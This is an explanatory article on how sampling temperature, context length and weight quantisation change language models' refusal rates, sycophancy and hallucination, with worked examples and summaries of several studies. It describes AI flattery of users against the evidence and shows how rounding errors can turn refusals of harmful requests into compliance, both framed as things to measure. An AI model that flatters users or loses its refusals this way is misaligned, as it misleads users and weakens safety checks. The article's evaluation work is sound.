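# How temperature, context length and quantisation change refusals, flattery and hallucination in language models

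## What do the three settings change, and how is behaviour measured?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Its behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training, but it also depends on how people run the model. Anyone with a decent graphics card can run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. Whoever runs it chooses how randomly the software samples the model's output (temperature), how much text the model processes at once (context length) and how coarsely the computer stores each weight (quantisation). People mostly make these choices to save memory, gain speed or get livelier prose, but the choices can also change how often the model refuses a harmful request, flatters its user or invents a fact. Most of the experiments that measure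 these effects date from 2025 and 2026.

The models in those experiments are mostly small and often older than the experiments. Llama-3.1-8B, which is frequently tested, has eight billion weights and dates from 2024. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, Qwen2.5 from 2024, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 from 2025. The leading open-weight models in late 2026 include Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 family. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of the Arena leaderboard, where users vote blind on models' answers, lists Kimi K3 as 22nd overall in the last week of November, with 1488 points against 1527 for the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Results for an eight-billion-weight model from 2024 may not apply to these newer models.

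### From logits to a chosen token

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the reply is complete.

The conversion from logits to probabilities uses a function called the softmax. With z_i for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, give it in the usual form:

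p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, and one above 1 narrows them. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the only candidates for the next token are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, with made-up logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The last two columns show how many of the four tokens two common cut-off rules keep.

| T | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Kept by top-p = 0.9 | Kept by min-p = 0.2 |
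|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 45.5% | 27.6% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 4 | 4 |

Temperature never changes the order of the candidate answers. Canberra leads in every row, and if the network had given Sydney the highest logit, a low temperature would only have made that wrong answer more likely. Freeman and colleagues therefore do not count temperature among the remedies for hallucination. Lowering it makes replies more repeatable but does not fix false or missing associations in the weights.

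Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. People write it as T = 0, although the softmax formula is undefined there and only approaches greedy decoding as T shrinks towards zero. Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but results can still differ between inference frameworks, the programs that run a model. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) cites a comparison by Masoudian and colleagues, who ran three models through five frameworks and got different benchmark scores even under greedy decoding. To isolate the effect of one setting, experimenters therefore have to keep the framework fixed too.

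Most software also applies a cut-off that discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, so k = 2 leaves Canberra and Sydney at any temperature, and the software rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, a fixed k can let gibberish through where the distribution is sharp and limit variety where it is flat. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, it keeps Melbourne too, because Canberra and Sydney together reach only 88.1%. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.2 and T = 1, the threshold is 12.9%, which excludes Melbourne.

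Both top-p and min-p keep more tokens as the temperature rises, as the table shows. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) criticises both rules for this, because a flatter distribution lets more low-quality tokens through. The effect occurs only when the temperature is applied before the cut. By default llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary hardware, cuts first, so top-p = 0.9 would keep three tokens in every row above. In La Rosa's main comparison of seven models, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

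Users who don't set a temperature get a default, which varies between models and tools. La Rosa found in July 2026 that the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sets 0.6, llama.cpp sets 0.8, and the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic set 1.0. Mistral's instructions for its own models suggest 0.15. Two users can therefore both report "default settings" for one model but have used different temperatures. The definition of temperature also varies. *Control the Temperature* (2025) defines it as a number that multiplies the logits, so a high value sharpens the distribution instead of flattening it.

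### Context length

Temperature acts on the logits after the network has computed them, while context length changes the logits the network computes and can therefore change which token has the highest logit.

Context length is the number of tokens in the model's input, including instructions, documents, earlier turns and the reply so far. The context window is the most it can accept. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which relate tokens to one another through an operation called attention. Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, key and value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the scores into shares with another softmax, and averages the values, weighted by those shares. The result feeds into the next layer and, at the end, into the logits.

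Because the shares add up to 1, every token added to the input reduces the others' shares. Suppose one relevant token has a comparison score of 5 and all the others score 0. With 100 other tokens, the relevant one gets 60% of the attention. With 1,000 it gets 13%, and with 10,000 about 1.5%. These figures are not a forecast for real models, which run many attention operations in parallel and can learn to give the relevant token a score much higher than 5. They do show why a longer input changes the computation behind every later token, even when the added text is unrelated to the question. The comparison scores also depend on how far apart two tokens are.

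The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the reply grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows in proportion to the context length. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each of which stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per token. At two bytes a number, that comes to 128 KiB per token, or 1 GiB for 8,192 tokens and 16 GiB for the full window of 131,072. At that length, the cache takes up more memory than the model's 16-bit weights. Some users therefore quantise the KV cache as well, which adds rounding errors to the stored keys and values but doesn't change the weights.

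Lengthening the context, unlike changing the temperature, also changes the content of the input, because the experimenter has to add text. Unless the added text is neutral or the experiment varies its content separately, the experimenter cannot tell an effect of length from an effect of content.

### Rounding the weights

Developers usually publish model weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, sets evenly spaced levels for a group of weights and replaces each weight with the closest level.

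Four bits can represent 16 levels. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, 16 levels cover that range in steps of 0.1, and rounding changes no weight by more than 0.05. If the group also contains a single outlier of 3.1, the same 16 levels have to cover −0.8 to 3.1, so the step grows to 0.26 and the largest possible error for every weight in the group grows to 0.13. The original levels store a weight of 0.10 exactly, but the more widely spaced ones round it to −0.02.

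Small groups limit this damage because an outlier affects only the grid of its own group. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains that a group in the older llama.cpp formats is a block of 32 weights. Q4_1 stores a step size and a minimum for each block, as in the example above, while Q4_0 stores only a step size and centres its grid near zero. Kurt also gives the standard approximation for the error, which has a mean of about zero and a variance of Δ²/12, where Δ is the step size. One more bit per weight roughly halves the step size and so cuts the variance to about a quarter.

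The step sizes take up space too, which is why the true cost of a format, in bits per weight, exceeds the number in its name. Q8_0 spends 8 bits on each of 32 weights and another 16 on their shared step size, 8.5 bits per weight in all. The newer "K" formats arrange weights in super-blocks of 256, divide these into smaller groups, and compress the step sizes as well. The suffixes S, M and L stand for small, medium and large variants. All of these formats come in GGUF files, the file type that llama.cpp reads. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists the following for Llama-3.1-8B:

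| Format | Bits per weight | File size |
|---|---|---|
| F16 (not quantised) | 16.00 | 14.96 GiB |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 GiB |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.14 GiB |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 GiB |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 GiB |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 GiB |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 GiB |

Q2_K uses more than three bits per weight, despite its "two-bit" label. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits, which is below the figure in the table. But the same paper reports that Q4_K_M shrinks the 16-bit file by 69.41%, which works out to 4.89 bits per weight.

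The experiments often use two other quantisation methods, usually at 4 bits. Unlike round-to-nearest, both first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to determine which errors matter.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that works through the network layer by layer and aims to keep each layer's output close to the original. It rounds the weights in turn, and after each one it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the error. For example, if two weights, 0.34 and 0.14, always have equal inputs, only their sum of 0.48 matters. If weights must be multiples of 0.1, round-to-nearest gives 0.3 and 0.1, a sum that is 0.08 too low. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second. The second weight becomes 0.18 and rounds to 0.2, so the sum is only 0.02 too high. The method could quantise a model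 of 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor.

AWQ starts from the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, a 2022 model, to 3 bits and measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). Perplexity rose from 10.86 to 23.54. It fell back to 11.39 when they left unrounded the 1% of weight channels that handle the largest signals. Choosing the 1% with the largest weights instead barely helped, at 22.37. Mixing precisions is awkward for hardware, so AWQ rounds everything but first multiplies the important weights by a factor and divides their inputs by the same factor. This leaves the product unchanged but shrinks the rounding error on those weights. Perplexity was 11.92 with a factor of 2 and slightly worse, at 12.36, with a factor of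 4, because the other weights were rounded more coarsely.

GPTQ and AWQ both minimise the error in a layer's output on the calibration data, and neither aims to preserve refusals or honesty. If that data contains no harmful requests, neither method specifically protects the model's response to one. Lin and colleagues also worry that GPTQ may fit the calibration data too closely and distort the model's behaviour on other kinds of text. The overview *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025) lists 3- and 4-bit storage for GPTQ and 4-bit storage for AWQ. Two copies of a model stored in these ways can also differ in the calibration text used.

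The GGUF formats allow similar variation. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide explains that one file can hold different parts of a model at different precisions, and that whoever makes the file can add an "importance matrix", computed from calibration data, to guide the rounding. Two files labelled Q4_K_M may therefore contain different numbers. An experiment always tests a particular build, meaning one quantised copy made by one method at one precision.

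### The decision margin

All three settings act on the same quantity, the decision margin. If a model can begin its reply to a borderline request in only two ways, one leading to refusal and the other to compliance, the margin m is the refusal logit minus the compliance logit. The softmax then gives a refusal probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)), where T is the temperature.

| Lead of refusing | Greedy (T = 0) | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
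|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | refuses | 73% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5, after a rounding error of −0.6 | complies | 45% | 48% | 49% |
| 6 | refuses | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 6, after a rounding error of −0.6 | refuses | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 94% |

The settings barely affect the request with a margin of 6, but the response to the request with a margin of 0.5 depends heavily on how the model is set up. The rounding error lowers that request's chance of refusal from 62% to 48% at T = 1, and turns a certain refusal into certain compliance under greedy decoding. Greedy replies are repeatable on a given build, but they can change when the build changes.

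A longer context can shift the margin as rounding error does, and by more, because it changes the input and not just the precision of the arithmetic. How much a setting matters across a set of prompts depends on how many of them are close to a tie. The average refusal rate does not measure this, because a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests may do so with wide margins throughout or with narrow ones.

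The two-option model is a simplification. A refusal can begin with many different tokens, and a reply can open with a warning and then comply, or begin to comply and then stop. The language model also makes a new draw for every token. If each draw has a 0.1% chance of derailing the reply, and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 draws derails it is 39%. Real errors are not independent, as Freeman and colleagues caution about a similar calculation of their own. An error early in a reply tends to lead to others.

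### Scoring refusals, flattery and invented facts

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Experimenters give the model a fixed list of such requests and label each reply as refusing or complying. A high rate alone proves little, since a model that declined everything would score 100%. Experimenters can check for this by measuring over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines, on a second list of prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) uses "over-refusal" differently, for a quantised model whose general quality has dropped by at least 5 percentage points while its refusals have risen by at least 5. This definition does not require testing any harmless requests.

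A simple way to label refusals is to search each reply for stock phrases of apology or inability, but this misses refusals in unusual words and wrongly counts replies that apologise and then help. The common alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads the reply and assigns the label. Kadadekar had one judge, Gemma 3 12B, label the replies and another, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 of them. The two agreed on 89.9%, which is good by the standards of the field, but no human annotator settled which judge was right when they disagreed, and some of the effects under study are smaller than ten percentage points. Labelling errors matter most when a setting changes the style of the replies, because the judge's errors may then change too. Kadadekar flags any case where the judge and the phrase search give refusal rates 20 or more percentage points apart.

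Some replies are neither refusals nor compliance. At a high temperature, a model can produce incoherent text, which a phrase search will count as compliance if it finds no apology. La Rosa describes the same problem in arithmetic tests. Incoherent text usually contains a number, so a grading program that falls back on the last number in the reply records a wrong answer even though the model gave none.

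Sycophancy, or flattery, is agreeing with or praising the user against the evidence. One common test asks a factual question twice, once plainly and once with the user stating a wrong belief, and counts how often the model switches from the correct answer to the user's wrong one. In another, the user objects to the model's answer without giving an argument. In a third, a judge rates how warmly the model praises bad work. Results may differ between tests, since a model may praise poor poems but still keep its correct answers in arithmetic. At temperatures above zero, the tests also need a control, because some answers will change when a question is repeated, even without any prompting from the user.

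Hallucination is the most loosely defined of these terms. Freeman and colleagues use Ji and colleagues' (2023) distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source material, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from it. For the three settings, it is more useful to distinguish fabrication from grounding. Fabrication means giving a specific answer to a question about something that does not exist, in the supplied text or in the world, such as naming the penalty clause of a contract that has none. Grounding means correctly finding a fact that the supplied text does contain. A model that always answered "the document does not say" would never fabricate but would fail every grounding question, so a test needs both kinds of question. Experiments with long documents find that a model can do well on one kind and badly on the other. Questions without any document test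 the model's memory instead. A wrong answer to one of these may be invented, or it may be a falsehood that the model learned in training and repeats at any temperature.

### Churn and net shift

Once every reply has a label, the experimenter compares two settings. Suppose a model refuses 160 of 200 harmful requests at 16 bits. At 4 bits, it complies with 12 of the requests it had refused and refuses 10 it had complied with. The refusal rate falls from 80% to 79%, a net shift of one percentage point. But 22 replies changed label. Each change is a flip, and the share of prompts that flipped, here 11%, is the churn.

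The net shift measures the change in the model's average caution. Churn counts the requests for which an earlier safety test no longer predicts the reply. A high count matters to a deployer who tests the 16-bit version and ships the 4-bit one, even if the net shift is zero. If 12 of 200 replies flip in one direction and 10 in the other, the difference could easily be chance, whereas 22 flips in the same direction would be strong evidence of a trend.

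The llama.cpp documentation applies the same reasoning to the probability that a quantised model gives to the correct next token. If the gains and losses in that probability are about equally large, quantisation is essentially adding noise, but if the losses are clearly larger, the model has become worse. This rule needs some care with refusals, because noise alone can lower the refusal rate of a model that already refuses most requests. If a model refuses 190 of 200 requests and noise flips a tenth of the labels on each side, 19 refusals become compliance and one compliance becomes a refusal. The refusal rate falls by nine percentage points, although the noise favoured neither direction.

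Sampling produces churn even when no setting changes. If a prompt has a chance p of drawing a refusal, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At T = 1 that is 47% for the request with a margin of 0.5 and about 0.5% for the one with a margin of 6. A study that draws one reply per prompt at each setting cannot separate this churn from the effect of the setting, and measured refusals do vary from run to run. Repeating each prompt several times helps, as long as the experimenter does not count ten replies to one prompt as ten separate pieces of evidence. To avoid this, La Rosa computes the margin of error by resampling whole test items, with all their repetitions kept together.

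## Does a lower temperature make answers from memory more accurate?

In tests of recent models, moving between T = 0 and T = 1 barely changed how often they answered correctly from memory. Users often lower the temperature for factual questions because they expect less randomness to mean fewer mistakes, which is true for one kind of mistake. At temperatures above 1, some models stop producing readable text.

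### Sampling error and false belief

A model can get a remembered fact wrong in two ways. A sampling error occurs when the right answer has the highest probability but the software randomly draws another one. A false belief, here meaning a false association stored in the weights, gives a wrong answer the highest probability.

For example, a model might face two questions, A and B, each with three possible one-token answers. At T = 1, the right answer to A has a probability of 0.6, and the wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.1. The right answer to B has a probability of only 0.3, and the wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.2. Raising each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the probabilities at temperature T. At T = 0.5, the right answer to A has a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 78%.

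| Chance of the right answer | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A (right answer leads) | 100% | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| Question B (wrong answer leads) | 0% | 24% | 30% | 32% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 51% | 45% | 40% |

With greedy decoding, the model makes no sampling errors on question A but always gives the wrong answer to question B. A higher temperature doesn't correct the error on question B and only moves the probability of the right answer towards one third, the same as a blind guess. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy would stay between 45% and 53% from T = 0 to T = 1, even though individual replies would vary a great deal.

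Whether greedy decoding is more accurate overall depends on how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy. Suppose a model is well calibrated, so that answers with a probability of 0.6 are right 60% of the time. On questions where its possible answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, greedy decoding is right 60% of the time. Sampling at T = 1 is right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, because it often picks the less likely answers. The advantage shrinks when the model is either nearly certain or purely guessing. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, greedy decoding scores 98% and sampling 96%. With ten equally likely answers, both score 10%. A low temperature therefore helps most with facts that a model half knows, and a benchmark made up of very familiar or very obscure facts will show little effect.

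The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling among the causes of hallucination, because both concentrate probability on the most likely tokens and so raise the risk of a confident error. This explanation fits question B but not question A, so experiments are needed to find out which kind of question is more common.

### Questions with short answers

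In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci measured errors caused by sampling almost in isolation. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and encyclopaedia questions, limiting replies to five tokens. For each model and question set, they kept 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly at T = 0, then asked each one ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B held up better.

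The selection of questions guarantees much of this result. Every model starts at 100%, so its score can only fall. The selection also removed questions like B, where some answers would have changed from wrong to right as the temperature rose. Fastowski and colleagues present their finding as a challenge to Renze and Guven, who reported in 2024 that temperature had no significant effect on accuracy in multiple-choice problems. The two results are compatible, because a model can lose some correct answers and gain others.

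The experiment does show that some facts withstand more randomness than others. Fastowski and colleagues recorded the temperature at which each question "breaks", meaning that fewer than half of its ten answers are correct. Question A above would break at 1.8 on their scale. They expected facts with a more spread-out initial distribution to break at lower temperatures, but the correlation was only moderate, averaging −0.48. Numerical facts were more resilient than other kinds.

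*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) is a better test of whether lowering the temperature helps in practice, because it kept the questions that the models got wrong. It compared T = 0 with T = 1, with all other settings unchanged, on 1,094 questions about little-known facts. It tested four recent open-weight models: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points in any model, and no change was statistically significant. Qwen3.6, for instance, recalled the full answer to 15.81% of the questions at T = 0 and 16.00% at T = 1.

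These models are newer and larger than most tested in this field, which makes the result more relevant to current use. But the statistical test, McNemar's, compares the number of answers that improved with the number that got worse, so it would miss any number of changes that cancelled out. The questions were also very hard, and a low temperature can do little to improve answers about obscure facts.

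### Long answers

A one-word answer takes one random draw, but a biography takes hundreds, and each token drawn becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model is writing about a scientist born in Prague, and after "She was born in" the software draws "Vienna", which had a probability of 2%. An Austrian school and an Austrian university are now likely continuations. One unlucky draw can therefore lead to several false statements, even if every later token is the most probable one at its position. Lowering the temperature makes that first error less likely.

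Small gains per item add up over a long answer. Freeman and colleagues calculate that if each of ten items in a reply independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole reply is right only 35% of the time. If a lower temperature raised each item's chance to 95%, the whole reply would be right 60% of the time. Real errors are not independent, though, and getting one step right can also make many later steps more likely to be right.

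In long answers, greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete answer because it picks the most probable token at each step. If a model gives the name Mary Jones a probability of 0.40, John Smith 0.25 and John Brown 0.20, greedy decoding starts with "John", the likelier first name at 0.45, and ends with John Smith, although Mary Jones is the most probable full name. Sampling at T = 1 would produce Mary Jones 40% of the time.

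*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of how temperature affects long factual answers. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model asks two natural follow-up questions based on the replies, so every conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. A judge extracts individual claims, searches the web, opens the cited sources, including PDFs, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages, imports and functions, and labels the reply as a whole.

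Fan and colleagues ran most models at T = 0 without web search. To check whether the temperature mattered, they repeated the test at other temperatures with two models, the open-weight GLM-4.7 in its reasoning mode and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the percentage of claims (or, for programming, the percentage of replies) that the judge counted as hallucinated.

| Model and temperature | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
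|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, T = 0 | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 | 77.1 |
| GLM-4.7, T = 0.6 | 64.6 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 60.3 | 77.2 |
| GLM-4.7, T = 1 | 69.4 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, T = 0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, T = 1 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 25.2 | 59.6 |

Fan and colleagues call the influence of temperature negligible. Each model's averages differ by less than half a point across temperatures. The largest gap, 4.8 points between two GLM runs on legal questions, doesn't fit a trend because the middle temperature did best. Each figure outside programming is based on at most 1,500 claims from 100 conversations. Even if those claims were independent, the difference between two runs on legal questions would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the test could not detect small effects in a single subject. The results do rule out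 temperature as the main reason for rates of 60% or 77%.

A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that temperature matters little mainly because models guess at facts they have barely learned. Fan and colleagues asked short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. If a model has rarely seen a fact in training, it may give several answers similar probabilities, or give the right answer almost none. Greedy decoding then repeats the same wrong guess. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) likewise found that temperature usually changed accuracy far less than the choice of model did, though its models answered from supplied documents rather than from memory.

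In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe molecules in plain language from their structures in SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of characters. The descriptions became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the same range in which GLM-4.7 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed no effect.

The scoring may partly explain this result. Yuan and colleagues used a scoring model to measure how well the statements agreed with descriptions by MolT5, an older model trained on pairs of molecules and texts. They did not check the statements against chemical facts. MolT5 can be wrong, and a true statement may lower the score if MolT5's description leaves it out. A higher temperature makes wording and content more varied, which could reduce agreement with any fixed reference text even if the number of false statements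 stayed the same.

The tasks and models differ too. A small model describing a molecule has many plausible continuations at each step, so much of the probability lies outside the leading token, where a higher temperature can amplify it. The replies in HalluHard come from much larger models, whose distributions may be sharper. Llama-3.1-8B was also poor at the chemistry even at the default temperature of 0.6, where the six tested models that do not specialise in chemistry reached consistency scores of only 7% to 14%. At a low temperature it may have written more generic descriptions, which are harder to contradict. Checking countable properties, such as the number of rings or nitrogen atoms, at several temperatures would show whether false statements become more common as the temperature rises.

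### Temperatures above 1

At every step, the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. Each is extremely unlikely, but a high temperature raises small probabilities relative to large ones. Suppose the one sensible token has a probability of 99% at T = 1, and 50,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 1% equally. The chance of drawing nonsense is then about 0.001% at T = 0.7, 26% at T = 1.3 and 96% at T = 2. Real distributions are less extreme because the leftover probability is not spread so evenly, but the example shows why a model can work well at 1.0 and fail at a slightly higher temperature.

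La Rosa observed such failures in six of 13 open-weight models. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, these six lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question that tests both knowledge and reasoning. The other seven lost at most 10. The six include Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, so the problem is not confined to old models. How a developer trains the base model further also matters, since Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points but Hermes-3-8B, which another developer trained from the same base model, lost 19.

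In the models that failed, the share of replies that hit the length limit or contained no recognisable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share with a wrong answer stayed level or fell. On the questions they finished at T = 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and OLMo-3-7B stayed within a point of their accuracy under greedy decoding. The other three were less accurate on the questions they finished, so high temperature also damaged answers that looked complete. Each exam had only 50 questions, so the exact losses are uncertain, but the failure is too large to be noise and also appeared in a second inference framework.

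Gibberish is easy for a reader to spot, unlike a plausible wrong date. Fastowski and colleagues tested temperatures up to 2 but could not separate these two kinds of failure, because they counted any reply without the correct answer as an error.

### What top-p and min-p add

Cut-offs such as top-p and min-p should prevent this collapse, because they remove the long tail of nonsensical tokens before sampling. They cannot help when the most likely token is wrong, because they always keep that token. They also do little about plausible wrong answers. In question A above, top-p = 0.95 and min-p = 0.05 both keep all three candidates at T = 1, so the right answer still appears only 60% of the time.

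*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p with an example in which a model has to supply the missing word in a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light. "Light" has a probability of 98.3% at a temperature of 1 but only 34.4% at 3. At the higher temperature, top-p raises it to just 38.2%, because it must keep many unlikely tokens to reach its target total probability. Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9%, and "sunlight", at 19.1%.

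They claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Part of their evidence was the accuracy of Mistral-7B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Sampler | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 27.2% | 22.8% | 25.2% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Top-p | 29.0% | 25.0% | 24.8% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Min-p | 29.2% | 25.9% | 28.1% | 26.3% | 24.6% |

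Min-p's much higher GPQA scores in the table at T = 2 and above show that it kept the model producing valid answers. That is useful, but the scores are almost no evidence of what the model knows, because GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, and Mistral-7B did not score much above that at any temperature. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that are hard to guess, accuracy with min-p fell from 35.2% at T = 0.7 to 6.2% at T = 2 and zero at T = 3.

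Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and rejected the claims. They found that Nguyen and colleagues had left out a third of the human ratings, those for plain temperature sampling. When they compared min-p with the other samplers in 12 tests, only one result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They also tested nine models on GSM8K, in versions with and without instruction training, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. When they tried the same number of settings for each sampler, min-p's best score was generally no better than the others'. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p scored higher than the others for two of 12 models.

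The disagreement is largely about what to compare. Nguyen and colleagues compare samplers at the same temperature, because users often choose a temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each sampler at its own best temperature, which is the fairer test for someone who only wants correct answers. La Rosa's results are consistent with both positions. He tested cut-offs on six models that tolerate high temperatures, and no cut-off significantly beat plain sampling at T = 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, although the margin of error allows for a gain of up to 9. On the models whose accuracy collapses at high temperatures, every cut-off improved accuracy at T = 1.3, and the best one brought it back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. *Top-H Decoding* (2025), which proposes a competing cut-off, also reports that top-p fails almost completely at T = 2.

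*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) measures invented facts directly, which GPQA, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro do not, but it covers only answers about images from a single model with three billion weights. Greedy decoding had the lowest hallucination rate of these four methods at 34%, compared with 36% for top-p, 42% for top-k and 43% for min-p. A cut-off may bring sampling closer to greedy decoding, but on this evidence it does not make sampling more accurate than greedy decoding.

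### What developers recommend

Developers' advice differs. Mistral suggests 0.15, which is close to greedy decoding, but Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0. According to guidance quoted by Fan and colleagues, Google has optimised the model's reasoning for that setting, and lower values can cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning tasks.

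Google's warning concerns loops in the long intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Such a loop can use up the whole reply before the model states any fact. Google does not claim in this warning that T = 1 improves factual recall, and the warning does not necessarily apply to other reasoning models. In HalluHard, GLM-4.7 ran in reasoning mode and hallucinated no more at T = 0 than at T = 1. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the category that includes failed generations shrank slightly for Qwen3.6 at T = 0, from 27.8% to 26.7%.

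For recall alone, there is little reason to override a developer's recommended temperature when it is between 0 and 1. Repeatability is a stronger reason to use T = 0, but a model that has learned something false will then give the same wrong answer every time. Asking again at T = 1 would sometimes produce a different answer, which would at least alert the user that the answer is uncertain.

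## What do context length and temperature do to answers about a document?

Models answer questions about a supplied document less accurately when the input is longer, and most also fabricate more. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 has a much smaller effect, except that on very long inputs, greedy decoding (temperature 0) makes some models repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

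A model that has been given a document can still miss a fact in it (a grounding failure) or invent one (fabrication), even though it doesn't have to rely on recall, the main weakness of answers from memory.

### A test with a known answer key

The largest experiment on both settings is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, a March 2026 preprint by JV Roig of the company Kamiwaza AI. It covers 35 open-weight models with 1 to 480 billion weights, and inputs of about 32K, 128K and 200K tokens. Each model answered the questions eight times at each of the temperatures 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. All 35 models ran at 32K, but only 26 ran at 128K and 11 at 200K, because the others did not support inputs that long.

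*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) describes the method, RIKER. A program first fills a database with invented people, properties, dates and sums of money. Templates then turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, in which the same names recur as they would in a real company. No language model writes the text, and none can have seen it in training. Because the database holds every fact, a program can mark the answers without a judge. In this first version, the 32K collection had 110 documents and the 200K collection had 637.

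About half of the questions in that version ask for a fact from a single document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. A model's grounding score is the share of these questions it answers correctly. Other questions require combining documents, such as counting one landlord's leases. The rest are trap questions about a person who isn't in any of the documents or a detail that a document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct reply to a trap question is "unknown" or "not applicable", and any specific answer counts as fabrication.

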